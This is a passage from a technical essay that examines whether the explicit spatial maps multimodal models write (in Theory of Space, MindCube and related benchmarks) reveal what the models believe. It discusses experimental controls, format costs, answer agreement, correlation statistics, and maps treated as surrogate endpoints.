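If the externalization gap is real and the model relies on its JSON map, it will lose accuracy on questions where the map implies a wrong answer. A researcher could test this by giving the model its own map in a new conversation, without the observations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro seem able to read a map almost perfectly, so if they scored well below their accuracy when answering directly, it would mean that their maps lack information they normally use.

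That information might not be a stored belief about the whole scene. A model that still has the observation log can answer a question about the lamp and the sofa by looking up those two objects, but it has to place all twelve to write a map.

An early mistake in the map may also carry through to the answer. If the model puts the sofa in the wrong place and then positions the lamp relative to the sofa, both will be wrong, and its answer may repeat the errors to stay consistent with the map. The control is to let the model write the map, then delete the map and any reasoning about it before asking the question. If the written map caused the drop, accuracy should return to its usual level.

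A recovery would also be consistent with the model's belief being richer than the map. To test this, the researcher could add a condition that gives the model the observations and its own map in a new conversation, with the map presented as someone else's notes. If the model corrects mistakes in the notes that it repeats after writing the map itself, commitment is the better explanation.

A strict format could lower accuracy regardless of what the map contains, because the model has to keep track of brackets and field names as well as the objects. The control for this is a map in ordinary prose with the same objects, positions and headings. A vaguer description, such as "the lamp is somewhere behind the sofa", would change the content as well as the format.

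Finally, asking for a map may displace better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro up to 32,768 tokens, so both could think at length before answering directly. A model might use that thinking to work out only the part of the layout it needs, but when asked for a map, it might spend most of its effort on the other ten objects and then answer quickly. An unrelated writing task of equal length would show how much accuracy falls when the model writes something other than a map. The researcher should also record how long the model thinks in each condition.

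Zhang and colleagues report none of these controls. More than one explanation may be true. A map might also help with some question types and hurt others, so a small overall drop could result from larger effects that partly cancel out.

### Writing down a spatial relation

In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Chenhao Zhang (2026), who is not the Zhang who led the work on Theory of Space, tested several of these explanations using written reasoning instead of maps. The questions had two possible answers and were about simple spatial facts, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. The models answered either immediately or after a few sentences of reasoning, in which they usually stated a spatial relation.

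On the main set of 2,850 questions, reasoning before answering lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 9.2 points in seven of eight open models and raised it by 2.5 points in the eighth. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reasoning, all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. So neither the length of the text nor fading access to the image explains much of the loss.

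The neutral text had this small effect only when it was a separate reply. When the answer continued the same reply, the text lowered scores by up to 9.3 points, because it changed which option letter the models tended to choose. A control for map writing should therefore use the same split into replies for the unrelated task as for the map.

To test for commitment, Chenhao Zhang made pairs of images that differed only in which shape was in front, and measured

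image effect = P(a | first image) − P(a | second image)

where *a* is the right answer for the first image. The effect is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference. For direct answers, it ranged from 3.0 to 76.5 points across seven open models. The next step was to keep each model's own reasoning about the first image, minus its concluding sentence, and swap in the second image. The effect was then only 2.0 to 8.9 points.

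The result was similar with real photographs and their mirror images, where the average effect fell from 69.6 points to 3.4. In 125 cases, the relation a model had written was already false for the original photograph, and the models never used the photograph to correct it.

In five of six models, replacing the first claim about the two shapes with a true one and letting the model continue raised accuracy to between 14.3 and 34.9 points above direct answering. Deleting the claim without replacing it didn't help, because the models made new mistakes as they continued.

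This is good evidence of commitment in small open models. It doesn't rule out a richer belief, because probes could still decode the true order of the shapes from the activations at the point where the models wrote a false order.

The strongest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, followed the new image when it contradicted what they had written. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which ran with reasoning turned off, stuck to their text as the open models did. On a difficult set of overlapping shapes, writing the map first changed the accuracy of these six models by between −1.6 and +1.9 points.

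Chenhao Zhang suggests that reasoning while answering lets a model recheck the image, although the comparison is between different models and the amount of reasoning Gemini did isn't reported. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro recheck their observations in the same way, they could recover from many errors in their maps, which would keep the drop small even if the maps were poor. But a single sentence about two shapes is much easier to check than a map of twelve objects, so the results may not fully apply to maps.

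### The cost of a strict format

Most research on output formats uses mathematics and logic rather than maps. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. Requiring structured output lowered accuracy in most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, but recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting the model reason freely before it produced the structure recovered most of the loss.

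A researcher can ask for JSON or enforce it by blocking any token that would break the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the two effects separately. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a rather uncertain estimate), and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, *The Format Tax* reports losses whether or not the format was enforced, so enforcement can't be the only cause.

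The amount of structure a format demands also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of a set of hard mathematics problems when its output only had to be valid JSON. That was 9 points below ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. With detailed instructions for a more elaborate JSON structure, it solved 34%. When it had to reply through a function call, it solved only 10%, because it filled in the fields without writing any reasoning first. This is an extreme case of displaced reasoning, and the syntax itself caused little of the drop.

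GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are recent closed models that can reason before they write, so having to write JSON probably didn't hurt their performance much. But these studies had models put their solutions into the required format, whereas explicit generation adds a map that the question didn't ask for. Models can also have trouble with maps in particular. In La Malfa and colleagues' pilot tests, a fixed JSON format led a Qwen model to list objects without stopping. A free-text map would still be worth testing, and it would be easy to add.

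### The same accuracy with different answers

Even with every control in place, comparing two accuracies doesn't reveal whether the model gave the same answers. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right directly and 57 right after writing a map. For *N* questions, with *d* right directly and *m* right after the map, the number right both times must satisfy

max(0, d + m − N) ≤ right both times ≤ min(d, m)

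The number of questions the model answered correctly both with and without writing the map could be anywhere from 17 to 57. If it is 57, the model lost three correct answers after writing the map and gained none. If it is 17, the model lost 43 and gained 40. Accuracy drops 3 points in both cases, but the first suggests that writing the map made little difference, and the second that it changed how the model handled most of the questions.

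Large changes of this kind do occur. On 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 1.6 points, from 78.9% to 77.3%, when it reasoned first. Chenhao Zhang counted 252 questions that the model got right only when answering directly and 227 that it got right only after reasoning, so its result changed on 30% of the questions.

The results were similar on VSI-Bench and a small version of MindCube, which are closer to Theory of Space because the model must combine several images. Reasoning before answering changed the average accuracy of six models by only −0.6 and +0.1 points respectively, yet the models' answers agreed with about 88 to 96% of the false claims they had written. Someone looking only at the averages might have concluded that the written text hardly mattered.

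Theory of Space ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 1, so some answers would change between runs even without a map. A second run of direct answering would provide a baseline. If 15% of results differ between two direct runs and 17% differ after the model writes a map, writing the map probably had little effect.

### Map-implied answers

A researcher can check whether a model's answer matches its map by having a program answer the same question from that map. Suppose the chair is at (0, 0) and the lamp at (3, 2), so the correct answer is that the lamp is north-east of the chair at "mid" distance. If the model's map puts the lamp at (3, 1) instead, the program's answer is "east, mid". A model that answers "east" may be using the map, while one that answers "north-east" has presumably used something else.

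The map's accuracy score can't replace this comparison. Putting the lamp at (2, 3) would be a bigger error, but the answer implied by the map would be correct.

For each question, the map-implied answer and the model's answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four cells.

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Map-implied answer right** | The model may have used the map, or may not have needed it | The error arose after the map, or the model ignored the map |
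| **Map-implied answer wrong** | The model used something better than the map, or guessed well | The map may explain the error |

Most questions in Theory of Space have many possible wrong answers, so the bottom-right cell needs to be split by whether the model's wrong answer matches the one its map implies. If the map implies "east" and the model answers "south", the map doesn't explain the mistake. The most useful figure is how often the model gives the map's implied answer when that answer is wrong. Agreement on right answers is weaker evidence, because two unrelated methods that are both accurate will usually agree.

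A few questions won't fit the table, because the map may omit the lamp or because a question about how to reach a given view may have several correct routes. The researcher should report these questions separately instead of counting them as disagreements.

Chenhao Zhang's results are enough to build a rough version of this table, using the spatial relation a model writes in place of the map. The percentages below are the products of the published accuracy and agreement rates for two open models on the same 1,600 questions, excluding answers that state no clear relation.

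| Written relation | Final answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 77 | 73 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | less than 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 5 |

The two models ended up with similar accuracy but made their errors at different stages. Qwen3-VL-8B usually wrote a false relation and answered in line with it. Molmo-7B-D usually wrote a true relation and then gave the wrong answer. It was especially inaccurate when the question reversed the relation. After an edit made its text correctly state that one shape was in front of another, it correctly answered only 17.1% of questions asking whether the second shape was behind the first.

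The change in accuracy therefore has two parts:

change = (W − D) + (C − W)

D is the accuracy of direct answers, W is the accuracy of what the model writes, and C is the accuracy of its answers after writing. The sum holds by definition, but its two parts can have very different sizes or opposite signs.

For Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger open model, the parts were −5.7 and −0.1 points. Its written relations were less accurate than its direct answers, as Zhang and colleagues suppose for maps. For Molmo-7B-D, the parts were +5.0 and −17.4 points. Its written relations were right 93.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for its direct answers to the same questions, but its accuracy still fell. Inferring an externalization gap from the drop alone would therefore have been a mistake for Molmo-7B-D.

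With maps, W would be the accuracy of the answers the map implies. If GPT-5.2 scored 60% directly, 50% from its map and 57% after writing the map, the parts would be −10 and +7. The map would then be much worse than the 3-point drop suggests, and the model's final answers would recover most of the accuracy lost. Zhang and colleagues don't report map-implied answers, but they have the maps and a program that generates the questions, so W should be fairly easy to compute.

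### Coordinates asked for as a question

The published scores seem to allow another check on whether the JSON loses information, because one of the nine question types asks for objects' coordinates as a plain list. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the models' scores on this question after exploring for themselves are close to the positional scores of the probed maps.

| | Coordinates question | Position in probed map |
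|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.0 | 75.5 |

It is tempting to conclude that with images, the JSON costs the models only about a point. But it isn't clear that the two columns measure the same thing. The map scores appear to come from the models' own exploration, because the researchers calculated them after each model had decided to stop. That makes these the right question scores to use. (From the scripted image logs, GPT-5.2 scored 64.8% on the same question, which would create a false gap of almost 23 points.)

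The scoring is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the map's positional accuracy but describe the score for the question only as a "coordinate similarity score". Even if they used the same formula for both, unseen objects could affect the scores differently, because the map includes only objects the model has observed, while the model must give coordinates for every object named in the question.

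In the earlier example, a map that places 10 of 12 objects with an error of 2 in a scene where L is 4 scores 0.51. If the model has to guess the other two positions to answer the question, and it puts both at the starting point when they are 4 units away, the overall error rises to 2.4, but the penalty for omissions disappears and the score rises to 0.54. The same knowledge would therefore score 3 or 4 points higher on the question than on the map, which is larger than either difference with images.

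Comparing the two columns therefore can't measure what the JSON loses. A perfect match would only mean that JSON was no worse than a plain list, which also can hold only one position per object.

### When writing first has helped

The earliest of these map experiments found a gain. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, the benchmark of room videos that Mou and colleagues later used. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model on the benchmark at the time, to mark the centers of objects on a grid and then use this map to answer questions comparing distances. They also tested it with the true map. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

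| | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own map | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| True map | 66.0 | 78.0 |

The model scored 46.0% without a map and 10 points higher when it wrote its own map on the smaller grid. Every score is a multiple of 2, which suggests that the researchers used 50 questions, the number of each type in the benchmark's smaller test set. If so, the model answered five more questions correctly with its own map, which could easily be chance. With the true map on the larger grid, it would have answered 16 more correctly, which is much less likely to be chance.

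The finer grid helped with the true map but not with the model's own. Perhaps rounding to a coarse grid hid differences in distance that the questions depended on, while the model's own positions were too inaccurate for finer squares to help. Yang and colleagues found that distances between neighboring objects in the model's maps were right to within one grid square 64% of the time, and that accuracy fell sharply for objects farther apart.

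Two things probably explain why the result differs from the one in Theory of Space. Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the question before drawing the map, so it could concentrate on the relevant objects. It was also an older model that answered directly without long reasoning, and drawing the map gave it a chance to work through the layout. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may already do that without being asked for a map. The older experiment also covered only one question type, which depends entirely on positions.

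By contrast, prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro for ordinary written reasoning with "Let's think step by step" lowered its average on VSI-Bench by about 4%, although it improved estimates of absolute distance and the order in which objects appeared.

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this more widely in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Across 13 spatial benchmarks, asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by an average of 3%. Six of eight open models trained to reason scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher when asked not to. One of the exceptions, GThinker, lost 23 points without reasoning, but mostly because it produced malformed output.

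The effect was small for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% when asked to reason and 69.7% when not, and none of the five GPT models changed by more than 1.23 points. These models may reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, which would make the two conditions similar.

In a further test, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain gray one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only 43.4% of the time when it reasoned first. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one of the trained models described a cave at the bottom of the gray image, gave coordinates for it, and answered that it was below the trees. Written coordinates can thus come from general knowledge about caves rather than from the image, and a full map written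 at a researcher's request may also include such coordinates.

Written reasoning can also reduce a model's reliance on a faulty shortcut. Many open models pick the lower of two objects in a picture as the closer one. Chenhao Zhang found that writing out reasoning before answering weakened this shortcut in all 13 models tested. When the questions were balanced so that the shortcut was wrong half the time, InternVL3-8B gained 4.8 points of accuracy. Models that already used the overlap between shapes correctly had less to gain, and some lost accuracy.

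Training may also affect whether writing out reasoning helps. On MindCube, prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason lowered its accuracy from 35.1% to 30.8%, but six of the eight reasoning models built on it scored above 35.1%. One of them, ViGoRL, was trained to attach image coordinates to each reasoning step and scored 39.4%. This fits the idea that models can learn to write useful spatial descriptions, but the gain may have come from the training rather than from the coordinates ViGoRL wrote. Across all 13 benchmarks, it averaged 60.7% with written reasoning and 62.5% without it.

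## Whether better maps go with better answers

A map could be a useful guide to a model's mistakes even if writing it down doesn't help the model answer. The main evidence for this from Zhang and colleagues is that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to answer better in the scenes they mapped better. For each sample, presumably one scene, they averaged the correctness scores of five maps and compared the result with the model's performance on the questions. They measured the relation with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

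r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here *x* is the map score for a scene, *y* is the model's accuracy on that scene's questions, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all scenes. The value of *r* is 1 if accuracy rises with the map score exactly along a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

All four correlations were positive, with p-values below .001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from *r*, the final one on the assumption that both scores follow a bell curve.

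| | r | Shared variance | Chance that the better-mapped of two scenes has the better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 0.418 | 17% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 0.466 | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 0.570 | 32% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 0.645 | 42% | 72% |

Shared variance, r², is the proportion of the scene-to-scene variation in accuracy that a straight-line prediction from the map score accounts for. Even in the best case, the prediction leaves more than half of that variation unexplained.

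### Many scenes and single failures

Correlations of this size are much more useful for comparing groups of scenes than for predicting accuracy on a single scene. Suppose accuracy varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points. For Gemini 3 Pro with images, the fifth of scenes with the best maps should average about 18 points higher in accuracy than the fifth with the worst maps. Knowing a single scene's map score would reduce the typical error in predicting its accuracy from 10 points to 7.6 for Gemini, and to 9.1 for GPT-5.2 with text.

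The correlation is even less informative about a single wrong answer, because it uses the model's average over all 27 questions in each scene. If a model misplaces the chair on its map and gives wrong answers about the lamp, both scores are low, even though the map error can't explain the wrong answers. To explain one failure, a researcher still has to compare the model's answer with the one its map implies.

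Part of the correlation may also be built in, because three of the 27 questions ask for the objects' coordinates, which make up most of the map. Suppose map scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on this question type and are uncorrelated with scores on the other eight. If scores on all nine types vary equally and independently, map scores still correlate with the overall average at 0.9/√9, or 0.3. Real question types are not independent, so this isn't an estimate of the actual inflation. Leaving out the coordinate questions would remove the problem.

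### Exploration and difficult scenes

Incomplete exploration can lower both scores. A model that never enters the third room can put at most eight of the twelve objects on its map, which limits its positional score to 0.67, and it must guess on questions about the other four. Omitting those objects is correct, since the model doesn't know where they are. But a correlation that arises this way shows only that models can't map or answer questions about what they haven't seen, not that errors in placing the objects they did see explain their wrong answers.

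A researcher can adjust for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly map scores and accuracy would be related among scenes with equal coverage:

partial r = (r_ma − r_mc · r_ac) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_ac²))

Here *m* is map score, *a* is accuracy and *c* is coverage. If coverage correlated at 0.6 with both map score and accuracy, controlling for coverage would lower the correlation between the two for GPT-5.2 with images from 0.570 to 0.33.

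Zhang and colleagues report no such adjustment, but their other results are mildly reassuring. With images, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 11 points lower when it explored for itself than when it read the scripted log, while Gemini 3 Pro's was only 3 points lower. If incomplete exploration were the main source of the correlation, GPT-5.2 would probably have the stronger one, but Gemini 3 Pro does. This is only weak evidence, because a model can lose many points on average while losing similar amounts in each scene. Repeating the analysis with maps and answers from the scripted logs would be a better test.

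Some scenes may also be harder than others. Zhang and colleagues kept size constant by giving all 100 main scenes three rooms and twelve objects. Mixing sizes could have produced a correlation by itself, since GPT-5.2's accuracy after exploring with images was 51.5% with two rooms and 40.3% with four. But scenes of the same size can differ in how easily a model can tell which way the sofa faces. A model might misread the sofa once when it writes the map and again when it answers, which would lower both scores even though neither error came from a stored belief about the sofa.

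To rule out difficulty as the explanation, a researcher could run the same model on the same scene many times and check whether the runs with better maps also have better answers. Averaging five maps per scene gives a steadier score, but it removes the differences between runs that this test needs.

### Why the correlation is weaker with text

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlation is stronger with images because errors in perception and unstable beliefs lead more directly to wrong answers. If there were 100 scenes in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's correlation is about 0.24 to 0.57 with text and 0.42 to 0.69 with images. If the two sets of scenes are treated as independent, the difference could instead be due to chance for either model, although it is in the same direction for both.

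A ceiling could also weaken the text correlation. With text, both models got more than 90% of the facing directions right, or about eleven objects out of twelve, so this third of the map score can't vary much between scenes. A correlation shrinks when one of the scores has less room to vary. If the spread of map scores falls to a fraction *u* of what it was and nothing else about the relation changes, the new correlation is

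r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With *u* at two-thirds, GPT-5.2's 0.570 becomes 0.42 and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.645 becomes 0.49, close to the actual text correlations of 0.418 and 0.466. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the map scores varied, so it isn't clear whether two-thirds is realistic, but they could easily check.

Random noise weakens correlations too. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the standard formula for this in 1904:

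observed r = true r × √(reliability of map score × reliability of accuracy)

Reliability is the proportion of a score's variance that reflects real differences between scenes. With only 27 questions per scene and a true accuracy of 46%, chance would make measured accuracy vary with a standard deviation of almost 10 points. If true accuracy also varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of measured accuracy is about 0.52. If the average of five maps has a reliability of 0.88, an observed correlation of 0.570 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.570/√(0.88 × 0.52), or 0.84.

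So the real relation between maps and answers could be much stronger than the published figures indicate. However, the correction magnifies any part of the correlation that comes from coverage or scene difficulty. It also assumes that luck affects the two scores independently, which is wrong if one lucky exploration improved both the map and the answers.

### When researchers improve the map

A more direct way to test whether better maps lead to better answers is to improve the maps. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, an ICML 2026 paper that builds on Theory of Space, does this with a group of cooperating AI agents, some of which specialize in perception, and keeps the map outside the main model. This reliably improved the maps of three frontier models, but accuracy rose, stayed about the same or fell depending on the model. The researchers describe this as a capability threshold and trace it to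 coverage, the fraction of the scene's objects that end up on the map, which depends on how the model explores.

Simple arithmetic shows why coverage could matter so much. Suppose a map has eight of the twelve objects, in a scene where the objects' typical distance from the origin is 4. Reducing the typical position error from 4 to 1 more than doubles the positional score, from 0.25 to 0.52. But if a question asks for the direction from one object to another, both are on the map only 42% of the time, so the improvement can't directly help with the other 58% of questions. With eleven objects on the map, 83% of the pairs are covered.

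Poor coverage more easily explains why a better map might not help than why it might do harm. Any harm may have come from the new system disrupting something the weaker model did well, or from the model relying too much on an incomplete map. With only three models, many other differences between them could also correlate with the results. Still, the paper supports the suspicion that poor coverage lowers accuracy and that improving the rest of the map doesn't fix this.

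It also reports that beliefs drift at similar rates in models that see images and models that read text. This is further evidence that the apparent memory loss isn't specific to images.

Improving a map may also stop helping once the map is good enough. Xia, Xiong and Pei (2026) studied a system that follows written directions through a building and found that, beyond a certain point, better perception no longer improved navigation. Theory of Space may have a similar plateau, because its questions use broad categories of direction and distance. A single correlation coefficient would not show this plateau, because it describes a straight line.

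A model can also get the layout right and then fail to use it. *Sophon* (2026), a spatial test for open models, reports a contradiction rate of about 25% to 30%, counting cases where the model's written description was correct but its final answer disagreed with it.

On the other hand, removing information from a map that a model relies on can lower its performance. In *MAP* (2026), agents explore a simulated household and build a map before they start a task. Removing the spatial layout lowered success more than removing the notes on what the agent could do with each object. More exploration also generally helped, up to about ten steps.

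### Training a model to write better maps

*MindCube* provides the most detailed evidence because it trains the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to produce different kinds of output and measures both its maps and its answers. It counts a map as an exact match if every relation between the map's objects is correct after it is aligned with the true map.

The first version of *MindCube* reported that training raised exact matches from 0.1% to 46.0% for maps that include the cameras, and from 7.4% to 73.8% for maps of objects only. The starting figures are uncertain, because the latest version repeats them in its text but its chart appears to show 11.45% and 16.64%. The training maps in these experiments listed the objects in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise from the camera's point of view. The latest version shuffles the order in its main experiments, because a fixed order gives the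 model a pattern it can exploit without understanding the scene.

The table gives the results from the latest version as percentages. The first column lists what each model was trained to write before its answer.

| Written before the answer | Exact matches, shuffled | Accuracy, shuffled | Exact matches, fixed | Accuracy, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 52.67 | – | 52.28 |
| Reasoning | – | 55.43 | – | 53.52 |
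| Map with cameras | 13.90 | 52.48 | 43.24 | 54.19 |
| Map of objects | 45.52 | 54.29 | 89.05 | 54.38 |
| Map with cameras, reasoning | 15.33 | 54.29 | 46.00 | 55.24 |
| Map of objects, reasoning | 35.33 | 57.81 | 73.81 | 60.76 |

The best model in the shuffled experiments, which wrote a map of objects and then reasoned, scored 57.81%, 20 points above the untrained model's 37.81%. Training on answers alone raised accuracy to 52.67%, so about three-quarters of that gain didn't require a written map or written reasoning.

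The rest is harder to attribute to the map. With the shuffled order, combining a map with reasoning scored 2.4 points higher than reasoning alone, a difference that could be chance with 1,050 questions. With the fixed order, the difference was 7.2 points, which is probably real. But the researchers had also put words such as "left" and "back" in the questions to identify the camera views. When they removed these hints and trained again with several formats, a map with reasoning scored 54.0% at best, compared with 52.8% for answers alone.

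The clearest comparison comes from the models that wrote a map of objects and answered without reasoning. Switching from a shuffled to a fixed order almost doubled their exact matches, from 45.52% to 89.05%, but raised answer accuracy by only 0.09 points, or one question out of 1,050. Under both orders, these models wrote better maps than models that reasoned after writing the map, but answered less accurately. The researchers conclude that a model can learn the structure of a map without learning how to use it, and that having to reason over the map makes the map more useful, even if it is less accurate.

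The researchers then trained some of these models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the rewards they receive. A response earned 1 point for a valid format and 5 for the right answer, but none for an accurate map. For the fixed-order model that wrote a map of objects and reasoned, answer accuracy rose from 60.76% to 70.67%, while exact map matches fell from 73.81% to 71.52%.

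Reinforcement learning even raised accuracy in a model with no earlier training on maps. In the shuffled-order setup, accuracy rose from 40.57% to 52.48% for the version that included cameras in its maps, though none of those maps was an exact match. One map listed a white jar as the only object and placed it and all four cameras at the same point.

### The map as a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a treatment by something easier to measure than the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. A correlation with the outcome isn't enough to justify using such a measure, called a surrogate endpoint, as a trial of heart drugs showed around 1990. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs suppressed them. But 63 of the 755 patients who took either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of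 the 743 who took a placebo.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. In their usual form, they require that the treatment affects the surrogate, that it affects the true outcome, and that the surrogate and the outcome are related. The hardest one to meet is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here *T* is the true outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment. If two patients have the same blood pressure, knowing which of them took the drug should not help predict who will have a stroke. This resembles complete mediation, but it is a statistical condition, and a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome can make it misleading.

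For maps, *T* is whether the model answers correctly, *S* is the quality of its map, and *Z* is any change meant to improve the model, such as extra training. The correlation in *Theory of Space* supports the requirement that *S* and *T* are related. The *MindCube* training affected both. If the map captured the whole effect of training, models with equally good maps should answer equally well. But reinforcement learning raised accuracy by almost 10 points while the maps got slightly worse. Exact matching is a coarse measure that could miss some improvements, but a broader similarity score also fell, from 88.79% to 85.79%.

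Comparing models in Theory of Space raises the same difficulty. In the text version, where the models explored for themselves, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same map correctness (80.0% and 81.4%), but their accuracy was 72.0% and 81.5%. A researcher would have expected hardly any difference in accuracy from the map scores. In *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, the maps improved for all three models, so the improvement alone could not have predicted which model would get worse.

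Prentice's criteria, like the demand for interventions, are stricter than a diagnostic needs. A map that gets most facing directions wrong can still help a researcher identify a problem with perception, but the researcher has to measure accuracy after trying to fix the problem.

Some developers already build this caution into training. Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, trained a model on MindCube with the reward

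R = C · [C + w · (R_retrieval + R_map + R_code)]

*C* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other terms reward the model for looking at relevant images, drawing a correct map and writing code that correctly describes spatial relations, and *w* sets their weight. If *w* were 0.2 and each term could reach 1, a right answer would earn between 1 and 1.6 points, while a wrong answer would earn nothing even with a perfect map. Deng and colleagues chose this rule to stop the model from earning rewards for its maps when its answer was wrong. *OmniView-Space* (2026) likewise rewards accurate maps only when the answer is right.

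This kind of training could itself cause good maps and right answers to occur together, because the reward is highest when the model produces both. A correlation measured after training would then be weaker evidence that the model derives its answers from its maps.
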